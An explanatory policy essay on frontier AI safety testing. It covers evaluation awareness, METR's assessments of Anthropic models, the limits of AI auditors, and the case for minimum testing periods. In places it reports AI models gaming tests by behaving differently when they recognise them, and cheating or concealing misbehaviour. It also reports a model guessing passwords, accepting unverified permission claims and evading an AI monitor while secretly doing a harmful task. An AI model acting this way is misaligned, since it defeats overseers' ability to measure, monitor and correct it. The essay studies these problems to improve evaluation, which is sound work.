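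Running the same tests for longer would not have solved this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations that it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. If it recognises half the scenarios as tests, testers will measure a rate of 6%. If it recognises nine-tenths of them, they will measure 2.8%. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not bring either figure closer to 10%. With more time, Apollo could have designed more realistic tests, but the model might have recognised those too.

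A model can also treat a situation as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined a long simulated conversation between Mythos 5.1 and a user who had become dependent on it, using a tool that translates some of a model's internal activity into sentences. The model behaved well, but the tool's output repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise. That possibility appeared in the model's visible reasoning only much later.

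cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports results from a similar method. In 43% of transcripts from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's AI judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped something it did. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

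If a model recognises a test, the results could make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The model may behave better to pass, but Anthropic also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to believe that a situation was fake and did something forbidden anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

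Good behaviour can even be a reason for concern. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

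### A short and a long assessment of the same model

METR assessed the same early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 twice. The table combines the METR summary of the short assessment with Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which describes the long one.

| | Short assessment | Long assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Observations from 23 September | 12 August to 29 October |
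| Evidence | METR's own tests, a questionnaire, a researcher interview | About 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use |
| Main question | How much AI research could this model do? | How much is AI speeding up research at Anthropic? |
| Answer | Substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to automate AI research fully | Models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |

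The answers are compatible, because a model can greatly speed up research without being able to do all of it. But the long assessment was much more worrying. On 22 September, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. In its short test of that model, METR had asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated research at the company. Six weeks later, METR estimated that the models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

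METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI would then have raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which is less than double. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Access seems to have been the main reason for the difference. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress, which is how Anthropic interpreted them in September. Scores from unreleased models, which METR could not have obtained by testing Mythos 5.2 for longer, made that explanation much harder to defend.

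What Anthropic tells the public also differs from what it shares privately. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. After reading the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

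METR still needed time to make use of what it received. The long assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for 11 weeks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had also acknowledged in September that its indicators lag, so it would have had trouble measuring a very recent acceleration.

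METR's estimate was imprecise even after 11 weeks with unusual access. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it has the same weakness as the speedrun. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

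### How far AI can replace human auditors

Developers increasingly use AI models to test other AI models. For its behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions. In each one, an AI investigator set up a situation and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and an AI judge scored the result on several dozen measures. If a person needed half an hour to read and score each session, scoring them all would take about a year of full-time work, whereas AI judges can score them in parallel.

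In the audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to accept a user's unverifiable claim to have permission, but it ignored explicit limits less often than earlier models. These comparisons are more informative than the scores themselves, which depend on the scenarios Anthropic chose. All of the results come from tests that Anthropic designed and ran on its own models.

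People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios, so the audit is less automatic than it looks. The alignment assessment as a whole also took many days of expert time, and staff reviewed hundreds of transcripts for it. They can reuse old scenarios for the next model but need new ones to test new kinds of behaviour. Anthropic lists several gaps in the audit, including very long conversations, models working together and languages other than English. More work could fill some of these gaps.

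Rare behaviour is harder to find. A failure that happens in one session in 10,000 has only a 34% chance of appearing in an audit of 4,100 sessions. Scenarios designed to provoke failures improve the odds, but only for failures that somebody has thought of. Anthropic used Mythos 5 to review the draft assessment of Mythos 5.1, and the review included the criticism that the audit had little coverage of some rare but serious behaviour. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise that behaviour well.

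An auditor can also see misbehaviour without recognising it. Anthropic used AI to check 800 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs that Mythos 5.1 was deliberately underperforming, and found none. By the rule of three, that would limit the true rate to about one transcript in 267, but only if the AI checker would have recognised every case. In another experiment, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to do a harmful task secretly while an AI monitor watched. The model completed the task undetected in 14% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without it. Anthropic had searched for the instructions that made the model hardest to detect, so these rates are not estimates of its ordinary behaviour.

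Manual review still catches problems that automated checks miss. Anthropic found the password-guessing problem this way. Its automated classifiers often could not determine whether an action in such a complex task was cheating. Its earlier checks of the training tasks had also missed some of the faults, partly because the older models they used were not capable enough. Anthropic has since found that weaker models detect more of these faults when given much more computing power and better instructions, so automation can make up for some of the lost human time.

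A short evaluation cannot make up for experience with a model in use. Anthropic constantly monitored how its own staff used Mythos 5.1 and found misbehaviour in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked. But staff had used the model for less time than they had used Mythos 5 when Anthropic assessed that model in August, so the company considered its evidence about Mythos 5.1's alignment somewhat weaker.

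## Whether AI models should have a minimum testing period

A minimum testing period would bar a developer from releasing a new AI model, or from using it for certain work, until evaluators had had a set number of days to test it. The case for such a rule depends on four premises:

1. Deadlines lower the quality of evaluations.
2. The work that suffers most needs calendar time, so extra staff and computers cannot replace the lost days.
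3. That work matters for the risks of AI.
4. A fixed minimum would protect it.

### Deadlines and quality

Evidence from other fields partly supports the first premise, that rushed testing misses problems. Hurried software testers find fewer faults in total, and drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline may have had more safety problems later, though researchers dispute this. For AI the evidence is mostly indirect. METR's long assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 was more worrying than its short one, but METR also had much better information for the long one.

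Testers may still have to hurry at the end of a minimum testing period, because a developer that is allowed to launch on day 21 will probably plan to. But they would have more time than most have now, and they would know in advance how much. According to miclchen, Anthropic described its arrangement with outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

### Work that needs calendar time

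*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that with more time, outside evaluators can design tests for a particular model, debug them, adapt them and run them again. This should reduce both false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overestimate one.

But evaluators can do much of this work before the model is finished. Suppose they need 15 days to build new tests, 10 days for elicitation and 5 days to check the final version and its safeguards. If they build the tests before the model arrives and do the elicitation on an early checkpoint, only five days of work remain when training ends. They save less time if the final model differs a lot from the checkpoint, because they must repeat some of the elicitation. Elicitation, interpretation and repair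 take calendar time, but a rule that counts only the days after training may reserve that time later than evaluators need it.

### How AI differs from drugs and software

A drug's late harms take time to appear, however many patients a trial enrols. Many AI tests, by contrast, finish within hours if a developer runs enough copies of the model. The main exception is behaviour that develops over a long run. Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects more capable models to have more problems that short tests rarely reveal, such as those involving memory, long tasks or swarms of AI agents. For example, if an agent starts to ignore its instructions only after 20 days of continuous work, running more copies would not reveal the problem sooner.

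A month of testing is more useful before a company publishes a model's weights than before it releases a model that runs on its own computers. The company can withdraw a model it hosts, much as a software firm can roll back a release, but it cannot recall published weights once other people have copies, and those people can also remove the safeguards. If someone steals the weights, the company loses control of them in the same way. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable risk, and testing before release would not reduce that risk.

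AI models also replace each other much faster than drugs do. Anthropic released two models 21 days apart in September 2026, while a minimum testing period of 20 business days would last 28 calendar days. The company could keep releasing models at that pace because their testing periods could overlap, but evaluators would have more tests running at once. If five companies each release a model every 21 days, evaluators have about 3.3 tests running at any time when each test lasts two weeks, and 6.7 when each lasts four. Unless evaluators hire more people, doubling the testing period might not give them any more hours to spend on each model. Quick replacement has one safety advantage, because testers can reuse their tests and a fault found too late to fix in one model can still be fixed in the next.

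An AI model, unlike a drug, may behave differently because it is being tested. A fixed testing period offers especially little protection against a model that deliberately behaves well during tests, since the model could learn from the published rule how long the period lasts.

The comparison with drugs therefore supports a minimum period mainly for models whose weights will become public and for agents that work for weeks at a time. An ordinary hosted model is more like software, which companies can release quickly and roll back. However, a rollback cannot undo help the model has already given to an attacker.

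### Existing rules and proposals

The table's wording of the two 2025 texts comes from miclchen. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the American order, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) gives Amodei's recommendation and Anthropic's policy.

| Rule or proposal | Length | What the period covers | Whom it binds |
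|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Time for evaluations | Companies that choose to sign |
| AEF-1 standard, 2025 | At least 20 business days, "often", for substantially novel systems | Outside evaluations | Nobody by law |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Government access before other trusted partners | Developers that volunteer |
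| Wang's proposal, November 2026 | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Wait before internal use, except for safety testing | Nobody unless a legislature adopts it |
| Anthropic's policy, November 2026 | 14 days | Wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic, voluntarily |
| Amodei's recommendation, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days | The same wait, for frontier developers generally | Nobody yet |

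#### The European code and AEF-1

Under the EU code, 20 business days is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods", which allows for exceptions. A company may be able to give evaluators this time without holding back a finished model, by letting them start on a checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what this means in practice.

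miclchen lists no outside test after July 2025 that lasted 20 business days. Developers may still have followed the code, because their own staff may have tested for longer.

AEF-1 sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. It states that evaluations of substantially novel systems often need 20 business days, but this is a weak basis for delaying every small update by a month.

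#### The American order

Under the June order, the government would have a model for at most 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. News reports sometimes present this period as a review that every model must pass, but developers need not take part, wait the full 30 days or get approval to launch. The government can also test a model while the company runs its own evaluations, so the order need not delay a release.

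The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the framework, which covers only advanced cyber capabilities. The framework's benchmarks are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, since they do not depend on developers for money.

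The government has other ways to delay a model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, reports that the government imposed export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the release of GPT-5.6. The essay also describes California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in January 2027. Neither law sets a minimum testing period.

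#### Wang's proposal

Wang would start the minimum testing period when a developer sends an auditor a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. The auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the company is using the version it registered. During the testing period, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing, but they could continue training it. Wang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Progress in methods would also build up during the delay and could produce a sudden jump afterwards.

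The minimum testing period would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the period, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making many small improvements. If "substantially" meant ten points on some scale and each version gained three, the fourth version would trigger the requirement. Less capable models would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint against a specific threat, such as a model that was already causing damage.

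Under Anthropic's narrower policy, staff could use the new model for other work on its first day, which Wang's rule would not allow. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it may grow longer.

### Would a fixed number of days protect the right work?

A minimum testing period guarantees evaluators time, but they may not be able to use it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of expert probing. If a company extends the testing period to 20 days but keeps the same limits on usage and information, evaluators may spend much of the extra time waiting. A better rule would also specify what evaluators must receive, such as enough computing power, the developer's own test results and a version of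 the model without safeguards.

A minimum can also become the norm. Suppose three companies give outside evaluators 5, 10 and 40 days. A 20-day minimum would lengthen the two shorter tests. But if the most careful company then decided that 20 days was enough, it would halve its own testing time, and the average would rise only from about 18 days to 20. This risk would be small with a 10-day minimum, which companies would recognise as a floor, and larger with a minimum long enough for them to treat as a recommendation.

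A fixed minimum testing period may discourage repairs. Suppose testers find a moderate fault on day 18 of a 20-day minimum, and retraining takes five days. If the repaired version counts as a new checkpoint, it must wait another 20 days, so the launch moves from day 20 to day 43. Without the rule, the developer could repair the model, retest it for two days and launch on day 25. A developer under pressure might therefore launch with the fault. Regulators could allow a shorter wait after a narrow repair, but someone would have to judge whether the repair had changed anything else.

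The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. A minimum testing period would help most where evaluators already have the staff, tools and information to do more testing and lack only the time before launch.

### What waiting costs

Waiting to release a better model keeps it from people who could benefit, including outside safety researchers and people who defend computer systems. It can also delay safety improvements. In *The Freeze Paradox*, a 2026 talk at QCon San Francisco, two Netflix staff members described a similar problem when companies stop all software releases after a failure. Bug fixes and security patches have to wait, and when the freeze ends, a backlog of changes goes out at once. Under a long minimum testing period, AI developers might similarly release fewer models with larger jumps in ability, which would be harder to evaluate.

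A company that waits alone also gives its rivals an advantage. The Straits Times cites Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days as a sign of this competitive pressure, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90. A US law could remove the disadvantage relative to American rivals but not foreign ones. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

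A minimum testing period may delay AI research only a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate when AI would far exceed human abilities. In their forecast, a 60-day wait before each new AI model could be used for internal research delayed that date by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock present this as a criticism, since Amodei hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. For someone who mainly wants time to test each model, the short delay is a reason to support the rule, because evaluators would get 60 days with every new model while progress slowed only modestly. Both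 estimates depend on a forecast that nobody can yet check.

#### The gap between internal and public models

The most serious objection applies to rules that delay only public release, because the company can use the model during the wait to build a better one. If its internal models are normally one month ahead of its public ones, a three-month wait increases the gap to four months. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this is dangerous because a model that automates AI research could pass bad aims to its successors before the public sees any of them. The gap also concentrates power in the company and leaves everyone else less prepared.

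The essay accepts that delaying a model's release probably reduces misuse in the near term, since criminals cannot use a model they do not have. It calls the effect over the next few years unclear and the long-term effect probably harmful, though this is far from certain. It recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

Wang and Amodei both avoid much of this problem by placing the wait before internal use. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton would instead let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. That would close the gap, but a company eager to use its best model would have a strong reason to release it early. Without a minimum testing period, Brinton's rule could make evaluations even more rushed.

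### Other ways to gain time

#### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn proposes starting outside testing before training ends. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog outlines a comparable process for a developer's own staff. They test the model for signs of bad aims, look for the cause, rewind the last stage of training as far as necessary and try again. Once the model seems well aligned, they release it gradually and keep monitoring it.

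Early testing leaves time to fix problems. Testing Mythos 5.1 at an earlier checkpoint might have revealed its habit of guessing passwords when rolling back training was still practical.

Developers who retrain a model until it passes its tests can end up with one that passes without being safe. Suppose half of all training attempts leave a serious fault and the tests detect 90% of those faults. Of 100 attempts, 50 sound models and five faulty ones pass, so one in 11 of the models that pass is faulty. If the tests detect only half the faults, the share rises to one in three. Evaluators can reduce this risk by holding back some tests until training is over, but those tests require time at the end.

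#### Periodic assessments and embedded evaluators

METR's long assessment of Anthropic covered the company's research as a whole, so it did not have to delay a release. In its 2025 article, METR also called for forecasting a model's abilities before training it and for more attention to security throughout development.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. They can learn how the company's systems work before a new model exists, so they should need less time to test it. But the company still has to agree to give them access, and daily contact with its staff could make them less independent.

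Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate assessment may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with further reviews after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes from day to day. Each finding would include the conditions under which it holds, and would expire when they no longer applied.

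#### Levels of audit and access

Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so auditors could not reach that degree of certainty today, however much time they had.

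Charnock and colleagues would similarly give evaluators more access when a model is a bigger advance. For a minor update, evaluators might only send the model questions and read its answers. After a large jump in ability, they would also get some access to its internal workings and substantial information about it. For the biggest advances, they could examine the whole model and retrain it for tests.

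A regulator could avoid much of the needless waiting by varying the testing period in the same way, with a few days for a small update and two months for a major advance. However, someone would have to classify the model before the full evaluation, and early results can be misleading, as METR's first results for o1-preview were. Wang's comparison with the last model to complete its wait has the same problem, so Wang would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption.

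#### Staged access

A developer can also give a model to selected partners before releasing it to the public. Their use can reveal faults too rare for a laboratory test to find. A fault that appears in one session in 100,000 would probably escape an audit of a few thousand sessions, but partners who ran a million sessions would encounter it about ten times. They would still have to recognise and report it. Trustworthy partners are also unlikely to show how criminals would misuse the model. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that limited access provides few of the benefits of a full release.

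Staged access would be particularly useful before a company publishes a model's weights. A company that first hosts the model for several weeks can watch how people use it and still withdraw it.
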